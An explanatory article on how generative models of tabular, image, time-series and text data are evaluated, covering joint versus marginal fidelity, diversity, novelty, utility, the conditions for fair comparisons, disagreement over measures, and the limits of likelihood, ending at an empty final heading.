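# Comparing generative models of multivariate data without an agreed measure

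## What does a fair comparison of generative models need?

A generative model is a statistical model of the distribution of some data, from which one can draw new records. A hospital might train one on its patient table to produce rows that describe no actual person but collectively resemble its real patients. *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026), an introduction for health researchers, gives the usual reasons for wanting such rows: they can fill gaps in incomplete records, add examples of rare outcomes to a training set, or stand in for data that can't be shared under privacy law. Physicists use the same families of models to generate particle showers, and chemists use them to generate molecules. All of these data are multivariate, meaning that each record holds several variables, which usually depend on each other.

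A *generator* is a trained generative model used to produce new records. A *measure* is a rule for scoring a generator or its output. Many papers call this a "metric", though many such rules lack the properties that mathematicians require of a metric. *Reference data* are the real records that a measure compares with the generated ones. A field has a *shared measure* when most of its researchers compute the same measure in the same way on the same data. It has a *benchmark* when it has fixed the data, the task, the measure and the rules for reporting results. Many fields that use generators have neither, so readers cannot directly compare the results of two papers.

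### Correct columns, wrong patients

The table below shows six real patients and six rows from a generator that draws each column separately.

| Real age | Real systolic pressure | Real diagnosis | Generated age | Generated systolic pressure | Generated diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 112 | none | 28 | 155 | none |
| 34 | 118 | none | 34 | 118 | hypertension |
| 41 | 121 | none | 41 | 162 | none |
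| 63 | 148 | hypertension | 63 | 112 | hypertension |
| 70 | 155 | hypertension | 70 | 121 | none |
| 76 | 162 | hypertension | 76 | 148 | hypertension |

Both halves contain the same ages, the same pressures and three cases of hypertension. The average age is 52 and the average pressure 136 in each, and comparing the halves one column at a time shows no difference. But in the real half, all three patients with a pressure above 140 have the diagnosis and nobody else does, while in the generated half, one of the three patients above 140 has it and so do two of the three below. The generator reproduces the *marginal distributions* (how each variable is distributed by itself) but not the *joint distribution* (how the variables are distributed together).

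Shrivastava (2026), in *Below what training size do deep tabular generators stop beating trivial baselines?*, tested this kind of generator on public datasets, alongside more serious ones. With 1,000 training rows from Adult, a census table, it scored 0.027 on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of a real and a generated column. Zero means no gap, and a sample of real rows scored 0.025, so the generator was almost perfect by this test. Shrivastava then trained a classifier to tell real rows from generated ones. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random record of one kind above a random record of the other, was 0.968, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. When both sets of rows were real, the AUC was 0.488. Classifiers trained on the generated rows to predict the table's target column reached an AUC of 0.496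 on real data, no better than guessing, while those trained on real rows reached 0.889. As the training set grew from 200 to 10,000 rows, the column score improved from 0.060 to 0.012, but the generated rows became easier to detect.

Whole blocks of columns can also be realistic separately while the relation between them is lost. *Synthesis of Ovarian Cancer Multi-Omics Datasets* (2026) tested a baseline that pairs one training patient's complete RNA profile with another's complete copy-number profile (a record of duplicated and deleted DNA). The two profiles were almost unrelated, yet in both patient cohorts the baseline beat three trained generators on average on scores computed from RNA alone. This is expected, since its RNA profiles are real.

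Checking correlations is not enough either. *Beyond Marginals* (2026) gives the example of a generator that matches the overall spread of salaries and the overall correlation between salary and department, but produces the same pay for engineers and administrators. This can happen in a firm with a dozen departments, but not in one with only those two, because equal pay would then leave no correlation between salary and department.

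### Why there is no error rate

The obvious score for a classifier is the fraction of test items it gets wrong, since each item comes with a correct answer. People agree on what an error is, though they may disagree about whether some errors matter more than others.

A generated patient, such as the row "63, 148, hypertension", has no correct answer to be checked against because it is not meant to reproduce any particular real row. The generator should instead get the distribution right. According to *Machine Learning in Epidemiology*, this is difficult to score because a generator has to match the joint distribution of all the variables, with no "obvious" target, whereas a classifier needs only the distribution of one label given the other variables. People can at least look at generated images to judge them, but they cannot judge a table of numbers this way.

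Yang, Eaves and colleagues (2024), in *Structured Evaluation of Synthetic Tabular Data*, put the goal in two short conditions. Write P for the distribution of the real data and X for the real table, which is a sample from P. Write Q for the generator's distribution and S for the table it produces. The generator should achieve

Q = P and S ≠ X.

The first condition requires the same joint distribution, and the second rules out returning the original table. If Q = P, every column has the right marginal distribution and every pair of columns has the right pairwise distribution. But matching the marginal or pairwise distributions does not guarantee that Q = P, so the column-by-column generator can pass the marginal test and fail the others.

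However, researchers can't observe P itself and have only one finite table drawn from it. A measure therefore compares two samples, which would differ by chance even if they came from the same distribution. The raw score mixes the generator's faults with this sampling noise, and it also depends on a choice about which faults count.

### Four qualities, and how a generator can lack each

*Fidelity* is how realistic each generated record is. A generator that produces a record of a patient aged 212 with a blood pressure of minus 40 fails on fidelity, even if its output is varied.

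Suppose a generator returns the same 70-year-old with a blood pressure of 155 and hypertension every time. Each row is believable, but the table is worthless because it lacks *diversity*, which is how much of the variety in the real data the generated records cover. Engineers call this failure *mode collapse*. *A Survey on Deep Learning Approaches for Tabular Data Generation* (2025) notes that pushing a model towards more diversity may also bring in outliers and noise, which lowers fidelity.

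*Novelty* is how far the generated records differ from copies of the training records. A generator that copies its training table has high fidelity and diversity, but is useless to a hospital that wants to protect its patients. Shrivastava writes that a method that wins by copying "has not won". Copying can also be partial. SMOTE, a simple technique that places new rows between neighbouring real ones, was usually at or near the top in Shrivastava's main test, but an attack that guesses whether a given record was in the training data had an average AUC of 0.740 against it. The same attack had an AUC of 0.530 against TVAE, a neural generator, which is close to random guessing.

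*Utility* is how well generated records serve a stated task. The generated half of the patient table fails if the task is to train a classifier for hypertension, because it has lost the link between symptom and diagnosis. A software team that only needs plausible entries to test a database could still use the same rows. Utility therefore depends on the task, and fidelity is a poor guide to it. In Shrivastava's study, TabDDPM, a diffusion model (one that learns to turn random noise into records step by step), produced the rows hardest to tell from real ones. Its average detection AUC was 0.808, against 0.940 for SMOTE, but SMOTE's rows generally trained better classifiers.

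### The conditions of a fair comparison

A fair comparison first requires training all generators on the same data and evaluating them on the same test data. Shrivastava split each dataset 60/20/20 into training, validation and test rows, used the validation rows to choose settings, and had the code check that tuning never read the test rows. *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* warns that using the same data to select and evaluate a predictive model can severely bias the result, and this also applies to generators.

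Preprocessing has to match as well. If one team deletes patients with no recorded blood pressure and another fills the gap with the median, the second table has a spike at the median that the first lacks, and the two generators learn different distributions. Shrivastava applied one rule throughout, replacing missing numbers with the training median and putting all other missing values in an explicit "missing" category.

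The number of generated records matters because the measured distance between two samples shrinks as they get larger. On Adult, a sample of 200 real rows scored 0.051 on the column test, and a sample of 5,000 scored 0.011. A generator scored on 5,000 records would therefore look better than an equally good one scored on 200. For images, Manduchi, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *On the Challenges and Opportunities in Generative AI*, estimate that a robust score needs around 50,000 samples. Slow models take a long time to generate that many, so people are tempted to use fewer.

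Equal tuning effort is harder to define. Shrivastava gave every tunable method the same 20 trials to find good settings. *Understanding Latent Flow Models for Tabular Data Synthesis* (2026) instead gave its neural generators similar training epochs, batch sizes and numbers of parameters. These approaches could favour different models, and neither is complete. Shrivastava left training length at a conventional value for each model, and concedes that one of them may have been under-trained. Tuning effort matters because, according to Shrivastava, a 2024 benchmark by Kindji and colleagues found that diffusion models perform best when tuning is unconstrained but lose their advantage when computing time is fixed.

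Researchers should also fix the measure before they see results. In Shrivastava's study, TabDDPM led on realism and a SMOTE variant on utility in most settings. Among the three neural generators, CTGAN leaked the least about its training data. On Adult's numeric columns, the column-by-column generator beat them all. An author who chose the measure afterwards could have declared almost any of them the winner. Shrivastava registered the main measure, the hypothesis and the conditions for rejecting it before the tuned runs. Shrivastava also predicted that the ranking of the neural generators would be unstable on small training sets, and agreed to give up the claim if a stability index reached 0.8. The index reached 0.806, so the prediction failed. If the threshold had been chosen later, such a narrow failure would have been easy to explain away.

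A fair comparison also needs repeated runs. In 43 of 53 combinations of dataset and training size, the gap between the two best methods was smaller than the variation between runs that differed only in their random seed.

The last condition is a *real-against-real score*, the score that a second sample of real data gets. It shows what a perfect generator would reach, and most scores are hard to interpret without it. For example, on a hospital readmission dataset with 20,000 training rows, classifiers trained on rows generated by SMOTE reached an AUC of 0.647, while those trained on real rows reached 0.656. On support2, another clinical dataset, with 5,000 rows, the AUC was 0.890 for a Gaussian copula (a model that joins the columns through correlations alone) and 0.943 for real rows. SMOTE therefore achieved about 94% of the real rows' improvement over guessing, which has an AUC of 0.5, and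 the copula achieved about 88%, even though the copula's AUC was much higher.

For utility, the real-against-real score is a reference point, not a strict ceiling. On a stroke dataset with 200 training rows, SMOTE scored 0.763 and real rows 0.745. Shrivastava attributes this to the small number of positive cases, since interpolating between them gives a classifier more to learn from than the raw rows do. For novelty, the second sample must consist of records that the generator never saw. Shrivastava's real rows came from the training data, so the copying measures count them as perfect copies. *TabFORGE* (2026) avoids this by keeping a holdout set out of training, validation and tuning. If generated records lie closer to the training rows than the holdout rows do, the generator may have memorised training data.

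### Three situations that go by one name

Researchers who complain that their field has no shared measure may mean that it has no measure at all. Manduchi and colleagues found something close to this in counterfactual generation, where a model should produce, say, the blood pressure that a patient would have had without a certain drug. They listed the lack of both benchmark datasets and measures among the open problems, so researchers there still have to create them.

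More often, several measures exist and the difficulty is choosing among them. For tables of health records, *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* reports that new measures appear frequently and that none stands out yet. In such cases, a paper can at least report more than one measure.

Scores are most misleading when papers use the same name for different calculations, because the numbers look comparable. *Diffusion-nested Auto-Regressive Synthesis of Heterogeneous Tabular Data* (2024) has a measure called "Joint", which checks whether each pair of columns has the right correlation or the right table of joint frequencies. *MargCTGAN* (2023) also scores "joint fidelity", but it uses the distance from each generated record to its nearest real neighbours, and from each real record to its nearest generated ones. Suppose half of all patients take drug A, half independently take drug B, and a side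 effect occurs in exactly those patients who take only one of the two. Any two of these three columns are then unrelated. A generator that fills in all three at random would get every pair right, so a pairwise "joint" score would not detect that half of its records break the rule.

"Efficacy", a common name for how useful generated data is for training a predictor, varies just as much. *Beyond the convexity assumption* (2025) tunes the predictors before testing them. Yang and colleagues use each column in turn as the target, so a model must predict age from diagnosis as well as diagnosis from age. Shrivastava computes the same kind of score with one target column and three classifiers with fixed settings. Two papers could therefore report different efficacies for the same generated records.

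### Within a field and across fields

All of these conditions assume that the generators produce the same kind of data. Researchers can compare two generators of patient tables fairly if they take care to use the same training set, test set and measure for both. A generator of patient tables and a generator of molecules can share none of these, and a score of 0.9 in one field has no fixed relation to 0.9 in the other.

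The usual candidates for a universal measure convert each record into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, often with a neural network, and then compute distances between the lists. Manduchi and colleagues point out that such measures work within the domain of the network's training data. Outside that domain, they seem to miss important features and emphasize arbitrary ones. For example, a network trained on photographs may not capture what makes an X-ray abnormal.

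A claim about methods can hold across fields, for instance that one family of models beats another on each field's own data and measure. Such claims still need care, because rankings shift even within a single field. Shrivastava ranked seven methods on four small clinical datasets and again on large datasets cut down to a similar size. Agreement between the two sets of rankings averaged between 0.57 and 0.64, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. A SMOTE variant almost always came first on the large datasets, but this pattern did not appear in three of the four clinical datasets.

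## How far do researchers disagree on measures, and what does it cost?

Since 2018, reviewers have counted the measures for evaluating generated images, time series and tables. For each type of data, they found dozens or even hundreds of measures and no agreement on which to use.

### How many measures there are

In *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures*, Borji (2018) reviewed more than 24 quantitative and 5 qualitative measures for image generators, mostly generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN trains a generator against a second network, which tries to tell generated images from real ones. The qualitative measures mostly rely on people inspecting images. For example, researchers may flash an image for a tenth of a second and ask viewers whether it is real, or show generated images beside their closest training images to check for copying.

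Borji thought it critical to settle on one or a few good measures, and listed seven properties by which to judge the candidates. A good measure should:

1. favour realistic images;
2. favour varied images;
3. favour models whose users can control the output smoothly;
4. have known upper and lower limits, and a known score for chance;
5. react to distortions, but not to changes that leave the meaning alone, such as moving a face by a few pixels;
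6. agree with human judgement;
7. need few samples and little computing.

These properties can conflict. Borji notes that testing whether a model fools a human judge, which may seem the ultimate test, can favour a model that produces only a small part of the data very well. A measure that closely follows human judgement may therefore miss a lack of diversity.

By 2021 the two most common measures were the Inception Score and the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which both pass images through the same classifier network. Borji (2021), in an update of *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures*, still regarded evaluation as unsettled. The update describes many newer measures, including several variants of FID, such as versions for video, for images sorted into classes, or with a penalty for copying.

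For time series, such as heart monitor readings, a survey published in 2024 also counted how often researchers reused each measure. It covered 56 papers containing 83 measures, found by searching Google Scholar and two digital libraries and screening the first 30 results of each query. Some of the measures came from papers about evaluation, and the rest from papers in which researchers proposed a new generator and needed a way to score it. The survey defined reuse as the number of generator papers that used a measure, not counting its first use.

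| | Measures from evaluation papers | Measures from generator papers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of measures | 28 | 55 |
| Average reuses per measure | 0.18 | 1.35 |
| Most reuses of any one measure | 2 | 11 |
| Share never reused | 89% | 53% |

In total, the 28 measures from evaluation papers were reused about 5 times, and the other 55 about 74 times. Researchers who studied evaluation for its own sake thus had almost no influence on how others evaluated their models. The survey offers only guesses about the reasons. Some of the measures were too new to have spread, and others may have been too complicated for the readers and reviewers of applied papers. Developers may also use whatever their competitors used, as several of the most reused measures came from a single 2019 paper on a new generator. The count covers only 56 papers, so it may miss reuse elsewhere, but the gap between the two groups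 is wide.

Even more measures exist for tables. Achterberg, van Dijk and colleagues (2026), in *Metrics That Matter*, report that hundreds are already in use, citing *Can I trust my fake data* (2024), by Vallevik, Babic and colleagues. Many of these must overlap, and Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested for redundancy in *One Table, Many Queries*. Their benchmark covers 56 datasets and 46 methods, and groups its measures under 20 headings, seven for generated records and the rest for filling in missing values and for prediction. The 29 generation measures they tested fell into 17 clusters, while 10 classification measures fell into 4 and 5 regression measures into 2. A single summary would capture at most 53% of the variation among the generation measures, compared with 75% for classification and 86% for regression.

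So researchers could drop a fair number of measures for tables without losing much, but many would remain. Wang and colleagues do not combine the scores for different qualities into an overall score. Among the general-purpose models they tested, a Gaussian copula came first on similarity to the real distribution, while TabPFN-3, a pretrained model, came first on usefulness for training predictors.

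### Whether common criteria make scores comparable

If researchers can't agree on measures, they might at least agree on what to measure. Eigenschink, Vamosi and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Generative Models for Synthetic Data*, proposed this as a way to compare generators across fields that had lost touch with each other. They suggested five criteria:

- representativeness, or whether the generated data as a whole follow the real distribution;
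- novelty;
- realism;
- diversity;
- coherence, or whether the parts of one record fit together.

They then reviewed generators of sequential data to see which qualities matter in each field. Realism and coherence matter more for text, speech and audio, where a listener notices at once if a sentence breaks off or a voice changes halfway. Novelty and representativeness matter more for health records and data on people's movements, which describe individuals who have a right to privacy. Researchers tend to assess representativeness with statistics, realism with human judges, and novelty with privacy tests.

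This gives a useful checklist. With it, a reader can see that a paper on patient records includes no test of novelty, or that researchers in two fields wanted different things. But it does not make the scores comparable. If listeners rate a speech generator 4.1 out of 5 for realism, and a classifier separates generated patients from real ones with an AUC of 0.8, both numbers describe realism, but we can't convert one into the other.

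Scores may not be comparable between datasets, even within one field. *OmniSynth* (2026), a study of measures for health data, damaged datasets in controlled steps and checked whether the scores fell accordingly. They mostly did, although some measures based on classifiers were unstable. *OmniSynth* still recommends treating scores as measures of relative quality within one dataset and one setting. If scores can't be compared between two hospitals' tables, they can't be compared between health data and speech either, even when the measure has the same name.

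Researchers also group measures under different headings. *A Survey on Deep Learning Approaches for Tabular Data Generation* uses five, including "alignment", which means agreement with expert knowledge of the subject. *Synthetic data generation methods for longitudinal and time series health data* (2025), a systematic review, uses only two and places fidelity under utility.

| Review | Data | Main headings |
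|---|---|---|
| Eigenschink and colleagues | Sequential data from many fields | Representativeness, novelty, realism, diversity, coherence |
| *A Survey on Deep Learning Approaches for Tabular Data Generation* | Tables | Utility, alignment, fidelity, privacy, diversity |
| Achterberg and colleagues | Tables | Fidelity, utility, privacy |
| *Synthetic data generation methods for longitudinal and time series health data* | Health records over time | Utility, privacy |

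A check that every generated patient's systolic blood pressure exceeds the diastolic would count as alignment in the five-heading survey of tables, as fidelity for Achterberg and colleagues, and as utility in the review of health records over time.

The two-heading scheme is common in medicine. The longitudinal review cites *A Scoping Review of Privacy and Utility Metrics in Medical Synthetic Data* in support of the scheme, and *Evaluating the quality of tabular synthetic data in health care* (2026) notes that earlier work mostly counted fidelity as part of utility, though it separates the two itself. The definition of utility affects conclusions. The column-by-column generator in Shrivastava's study matched each column almost perfectly, yet classifiers trained on its rows did no better than guessing, so a paper could truthfully report that it had high utility or none, depending on the definition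 used.

The longitudinal review translates between the schemes. For example, distances between distributions become "descriptive utility", and the accuracy of trained predictors becomes "predictive utility". This helps readers find the corresponding numbers in two papers. The review adds that any deeper comparison still depends on the use.

### What the disagreement costs

The most basic problem is that two teams can compute the same measure and get different scores. FID is the best-known example. As Borji recounts, Parmar and colleagues showed in 2021 that each implementation of FID processed images differently before scoring them. Common software libraries often leave visible artefacts when they shrink images, and small choices like these could lead to "vastly different" scores. Parmar's team published a standard procedure and a library in response. Chong and Forsyth had found in 2020 that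 FID is also biased when computed from a limited sample, and that the size of the bias depends on the generator as well as the number of images. Using the same number of images for two generators therefore doesn't make the comparison fair.

Measures for tabular data have similar problems. β-recall, a measure of diversity, is the share of real records that have a generated record nearby. How near depends on a setting, k, the number of neighbours that define the neighbourhood. According to Achterberg and colleagues, the original paper suggests a k of 5, but most implementations use 2. With the smaller k, a real record counts only if a generated one lies very close to it. The score then closely tracks measures of memorisation, so a generator can raise its diversity score by copying real records.

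The test that uses a classifier to tell real rows from generated ones depends just as much on which classifier is used. Achterberg and colleagues report that many recent papers, and the popular library SDMetrics, use logistic regression, which gives each column a weight and adds up the results. Logistic regression would give a probability of one half to every row in the earlier table of six real and six generated patients, because the columns match when compared one at a time. A decision tree could learn that a patient with a pressure above 140 and no diagnosis must be generated. The same generator would therefore look perfect in a paper that used logistic regression and poor in one that used a decision tree, even though both papers would call the test by the same name.

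Some published definitions of measures are too incomplete for another team to reproduce. The 2024 time-series survey describes a paper that scored its generator with dynamic time warping, a distance between two series that allows for stretching in time. The paper did not explain how to turn distances between individual series into a score for two whole datasets. Another team would have to guess whether to average over all pairs, random pairs, or only pairs that belong together. The survey reports that many measures are insufficiently defined and have no public code.

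Results may also be inconsistent across studies even when every team has done its work correctly. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in the position paper *Fairness Failure in Generative Models is an Evaluation Problem*, demonstrate this with text. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, write about people in four occupations, described as male or female and as Christian or Muslim, and counted stereotyped keywords. They assumed that a typical audit would flag a rate above 5%. All four groups exceeded that rate when the model continued a story, but none did when it wrote a human resources memo. An auditor who used only stories and one who used only memos would therefore publish opposite conclusions, though both would be right about their own test. Anyone who later claimed to have reduced the bias would have to show it with the same prompts.

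With this much freedom, authors can also pick the measure on which their model scores best. The choice can matter, since the winner in Shrivastava's study changed with the measure. In the time-series survey, 55 of the 83 measures first appeared in papers whose authors used them to score their own generators. That is a conflict of interest but not evidence of abuse, since a generator built for a new purpose may need a new measure. Vladimirova and colleagues treat selective choice as a risk and point out that it can be unintentional. Proving it in a particular case would require knowing which measures the authors computed but left out, and papers seldom disclose this. These studies show that authors have the opportunity to choose selectively, but how often this changes the result is unknown.

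A hospital that wants a suitable generator gets little help from this literature. In *A Multifaceted benchmarking of synthetic electronic health record generation models*, Yan, Yan and colleagues (2022) observed that there was no systematic way to determine which methods suited which uses, and built a benchmark to provide one. In *Sequential versus fully conditional specification for tree-based synthesis of health data*, Chapelle and Sedki (2026) found no recommendation even for the much narrower choice between two approaches that both use decision trees. The sequential approach fills the columns one after another, for instance age, then blood pressure given age, then diagnosis given both. The fully conditional approach starts with random values and repeatedly redraws each column given all the others.

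Chapelle and Sedki compared the sequential and fully conditional approaches on medical datasets, using several measures of risk and utility, some of them new. They found neither better in general, so users still have no ranking of the two. This may reflect the approaches themselves rather than a fault in the measures. The more practical findings did not depend on the choice of quality score. The sequential approach is sensitive to the order of the columns, while the fully conditional one has more settings and needs more computing. *Breaking the Quality-Privacy Tradeoff in Tabular Data Generation via In-Context Learning* (2026) notes more generally that existing quality measures often rank generators inconsistently.

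### Which differences have a reason

Disagreement over measures can be reasonable, because people want generated data for different purposes and should measure different things. Achterberg and colleagues reject the idea of one set of measures that is valid everywhere and propose four questions instead: what task the data will serve, whether the aim is to choose a generator or to release a dataset, what field the data come from, and what the data look like, including their size, column types and missing values.

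The choice of measure can depend on who will use it and in what field. Someone choosing between generators needs a few numbers that are easy to rank. To release a dataset, however, someone has to convince a privacy officer, who will learn little from a Jensen–Shannon distance (a common measure of the gap between two distributions) of 0.25, and more from a plot of each column and a realistic attempt to extract personal information. Fields can also differ on whether a generator should reproduce rare cases. In health data it should when those cases are the main interest, as in the study of rare diseases. In census data an unusual household is easy to identify, so statisticians often prefer to remove or alter it.

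Purpose also matters when measures look interchangeable. Achterberg and colleagues complain that researchers often swap one statistical distance for another without considering which suits the data. In a small demonstration, they distorted a simple distribution in five ways, keeping the Jensen–Shannon distance at about 0.36. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which heavily penalises a generator for leaving out values that really occur, ranged from 0.45 when the output was too spread out to 3.74 when it was too narrow. A team that fears losing rare patients therefore has a reason to prefer the Kullback–Leibler divergence, while the Jensen–Shannon distance is a sensible choice for a balanced overall summary.

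This justifies some of the variety, but much of what the reviewers found has no such justification. One test is whether a choice would change if the purpose changed. A statistical office that leaves outliers out of its assessment would include them if it were studying fraud, so its choice passes. No purpose requires a particular function for shrinking images, or the neighbourhood size of 2 that a programmer set in a library. Using logistic regression as the default classifier also fails the test, unless researchers specifically want to know whether a simple model can detect the difference. Achterberg and colleagues observe that researchers tend to reuse measures they saw in earlier papers or can find in convenient software. They mention Jeffreys divergence, which researchers rarely use for generated data although it resembles the Jensen–Shannon distance.

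A team that reuses its competitors' measure can compare its results with theirs, even if the measure is mediocre. This is a good reason to report the old measure beside a better one, but a weak reason to report the old one alone, since agreement on a poor measure can hide real faults. Achterberg and colleagues cite work by Scassola and colleagues in which generators that could not learn any relation between columns scored very highly on Trend, a widely used SDMetrics score that is supposed to test those relations.

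The audit by Wang and colleagues suggests, roughly, that less than half of the variety among measures for tables is arbitrary. It grouped 29 measures into 17 clusters, so at most 12 repeat what another measure already covers. However, the audit could not count the arbitrary settings inside each measure, which caused most of the problems with FID, β-recall and the classifier test. These settings are much easier to standardize than the measures themselves, because researchers can agree on a value for k without changing what they want to assess.

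Borji's wish for one or a few measures and the case for choosing by purpose are therefore less opposed than they seem, because researchers could agree on a few measures for each purpose, with fixed settings. Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues (2025) tried this for privacy in *A consensus privacy metrics framework for synthetic data*, which brought together 15 authors from universities, hospitals and other institutions. According to Achterberg and colleagues, one of its recommendations covers attacks that use generated data to guess a sensitive fact about a person, such as a diagnosis. Evaluators should compare the attacker's success with what anyone could guess from general population data, and suspect a leak only if the generated data make the guess substantially more reliable. This settles how to compute and read the score, but there is still no clear threshold or legal precedent for how low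 the score must be before a hospital may publish the data.

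## Can likelihood serve as the common measure?

Before most of these measures existed, statisticians had a standard way to score a model of a distribution, which was to check how probable the model made real records it had not seen. This score, the *likelihood*, needs no embedding, human judge or choice of task. Borji describes it as the de facto standard for training and evaluating generative models, and it is the obvious candidate for a shared measure.

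### What likelihood rewards

Suppose there are N held-out records, and Q(x) is the probability that the generator gives to record x. The average log-likelihood is

L = (1/N) × [log Q(x₁) + log Q(x₂) + … + log Q(x_N)].

A higher L is better. L is measured in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms. For continuous variables, Q(x) is a density, or probability per unit of measurement. Language researchers usually report *perplexity*, the exponential of −L, where L is averaged over tokens (words or pieces of words). A perplexity of 20 means the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens.

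As the test set grows, L normally approaches

−H(P) − KL(P‖Q).

H(P) is the entropy of the real data, which measures how unpredictable they are. KL(P‖Q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log P(x) − log Q(x) over real records. It is zero if Q = P and positive otherwise. Since H(P) is the same for every generator, ranking generators by likelihood means ranking them by KL(P‖Q).

In the earlier table of six real patients, half had both high pressure and a diagnosis of hypertension, and half had neither. A perfect generator would give each of these combinations a probability of 1/2 and score ln(1/2) = −0.69. The column-by-column generator gives 1/4 to each of the four possible combinations and scores ln(1/4) = −1.39. The difference of 0.69 nats is the column-by-column generator's KL divergence, so likelihood detects the fault that the column tests missed.

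Likelihood also penalises a lack of diversity, because a generator that gives zero probability to a kind of patient in the test set gets a log-likelihood of minus infinity. A generator that can only return its training rows fails for the same reason.

### Good scores with bad records, and the reverse

Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, showed that likelihood can nevertheless say little about the quality of generated records. They considered a good density model p and a bad one q, such as pure noise, and mixed them:

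0.01 p(x) + 0.99 q(x).

This generator outputs noise 99% of the time. But its density at any real record is at least 0.01 p(x), so

log[0.01 p(x) + 0.99 q(x)] ≥ log p(x) − log 100.

It therefore loses at most ln 100, or about 4.6 nats per record, compared with the good model.

Whether 4.6 nats is a lot depends on the number of variables. The log-likelihood of a record is roughly a sum of contributions from its variables, so differences between models tend to grow with the number of variables, while the penalty stays at ln 100. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small colour photographs, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in total, so the penalty is about 0.002 bits per value. Theis and colleagues note that the likelihoods of different models on this dataset can differ by thousands of nats.

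The penalty is much easier to see in narrow tables. In the two-variable patient example, losing the whole link between pressure and diagnosis resulted in a penalty of only 0.69 nats, so a penalty of several nats would be obvious. The argument is therefore a serious objection to likelihood for images or wide genetic profiles, but a weaker one for a table with five columns.

Conversely, a generator that stores its training images and adds imperceptible noise to them produces images that look excellent, but its likelihood on new images is very poor. Suppose a generator stores blood pressures and adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 mmHg. A held-out pressure only 1 mmHg from the nearest stored value is 20 standard deviations away, which lowers its log-likelihood by about 200 nats.

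The two constructions can be combined by making the 99% near-copies of training images instead of noise. Almost every output then looks real, and the log-likelihood again falls by at most 4.6 nats. A generator that copies 99% of the time can therefore still have a high likelihood, although one that only copies will have a low likelihood.

The noisy mixture can still be good at filling in missing pixels or classifying images, so Theis and colleagues did not conclude that likelihood is useless. The good component gives a real image a much higher likelihood than the noise component does, so the mixture's predictions about that image come almost entirely from the good component. A hospital could use such a model to fill gaps in real records, but not to generate records for publication.

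These examples are artificial, and Theis and colleagues cite some contrary evidence from a 2013 study, in which models with higher likelihood were better at fooling human observers. However, the study used small image patches, and all of its models were trained to minimise KL divergence.

More recent work shows that the conflict also occurs between serious models. *Breaking the Likelihood–Quality Trade-off in Diffusion Models by Merging Pretrained Experts* (Esfandiari, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) compares two diffusion models on CIFAR-10, EDM, which was designed for image quality, and VDM, which was designed for likelihood. It also includes a merged model that uses EDM for the early, noisy steps of generation and VDM for the last steps. The table gives each model's negative log-likelihood, in bits per number, and its FID. Lower is better for both.

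| Model | Bits per number | FID |
|---|---|---|
| EDM | 3.21 | 2.02 |
| VDM | 2.64 | 9.37 |
| Merged, switching later | 2.63 | 2.01 |
| Merged, switching earlier | 2.62 | 2.14 |

EDM is clearly better on FID and VDM on likelihood. Esfandiari and colleagues say this is because likelihood is very sensitive to fine pixel statistics, while perceived quality depends mainly on the overall structure of the image. The merged model does well on both, so the conflict is not inevitable. But a researcher who ranked EDM and VDM by likelihood alone would get the order of their image quality wrong.

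The gap is not always this large. *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (2025) reports that models with better likelihood often have slightly worse FID, but that images from the two models it compares look the same. Likelihood is also a poor guide to the quality of single images. *Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that keeping the 10,000 most likely of 12,000 generated images favoured simple pictures with clean backgrounds rather than good ones.

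### Generators without a usable density

Many generators can produce records but cannot compute how probable a given record is. A GAN turns random numbers into images, and computing the probability of one image would require adding up the probabilities of all the random inputs that could produce it. Some diffusion models of text have the same problem, because the number of paths from noise to a given sentence grows exponentially with the sentence's length.

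Researchers once tried to get around this with Parzen windows. They drew many samples from the generator, placed a small Gaussian bump on each, and used the sum of the bumps as the density. Theis and colleagues found that even for image patches of 6 by 6 pixels, no feasible number of samples brought the estimate close to the true value. The estimate also cannot identify the best generator. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, real images scored 243 nats and a GAN 225. A crude generator that only returned 10,000 cluster centres of the training images scored 313, although its true log-likelihood was minus infinity.

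Annealed importance sampling estimates likelihood through a series of intermediate distributions. It is slower than Parzen windows, but Borji reports that it was about a hundred times as accurate. Some generators, however, have no well-defined likelihood, so researchers have to substitute a different probabilistic model, as in *On the Quantitative Analysis of Decoder-Based Generative Models* (2016), and the score then depends partly on that substitute.

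For diffusion models of text, researchers have mostly turned to "generative perplexity". They let the generator write, and then compute how predictable its text is to another language model, usually an older one called GPT-2 large. Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, show what goes wrong. If G is the generator and R the scoring model, the logarithm of this score is proportional to

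H(G) + KL(G‖R).

In ordinary perplexity, the entropy term is that of the real data, so it is the same for every model being compared. When a scoring model evaluates generated text, the term is the generator's own entropy, and a generator can improve its score by producing less varied text. The best possible generator by this measure always outputs the single text to which the scoring model assigns the highest probability.

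Franca and Tong also built untrained generators. One cycles through the 400 most common tokens in a collection of web text and outputs the same meaningless list every time. Its generative perplexity was 19.6, slightly better than the 20.7 of Plaid, a trained diffusion model with 1.3 billion parameters. On another collection, a similar list of 64 tokens scored 29.4, better than the 56.9 for real text. Anyone who computed a real-against-real score would have seen the problem.

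For other generators, only a bound on the likelihood is available. The true value is at least as good as the bound, but nobody knows by how much. Esfandiari and colleagues computed two bounds for the same VDM model and got 2.64 and 2.66 bits per number. The 0.02 difference is as large as the merged model's best improvement over VDM, and about ten times what the generator that outputs 99% noise would lose. Franca and Tong add that bounds are tighter for some families of models than for others, so a model may appear worse only because its bound is looser.

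### Units and discrete columns

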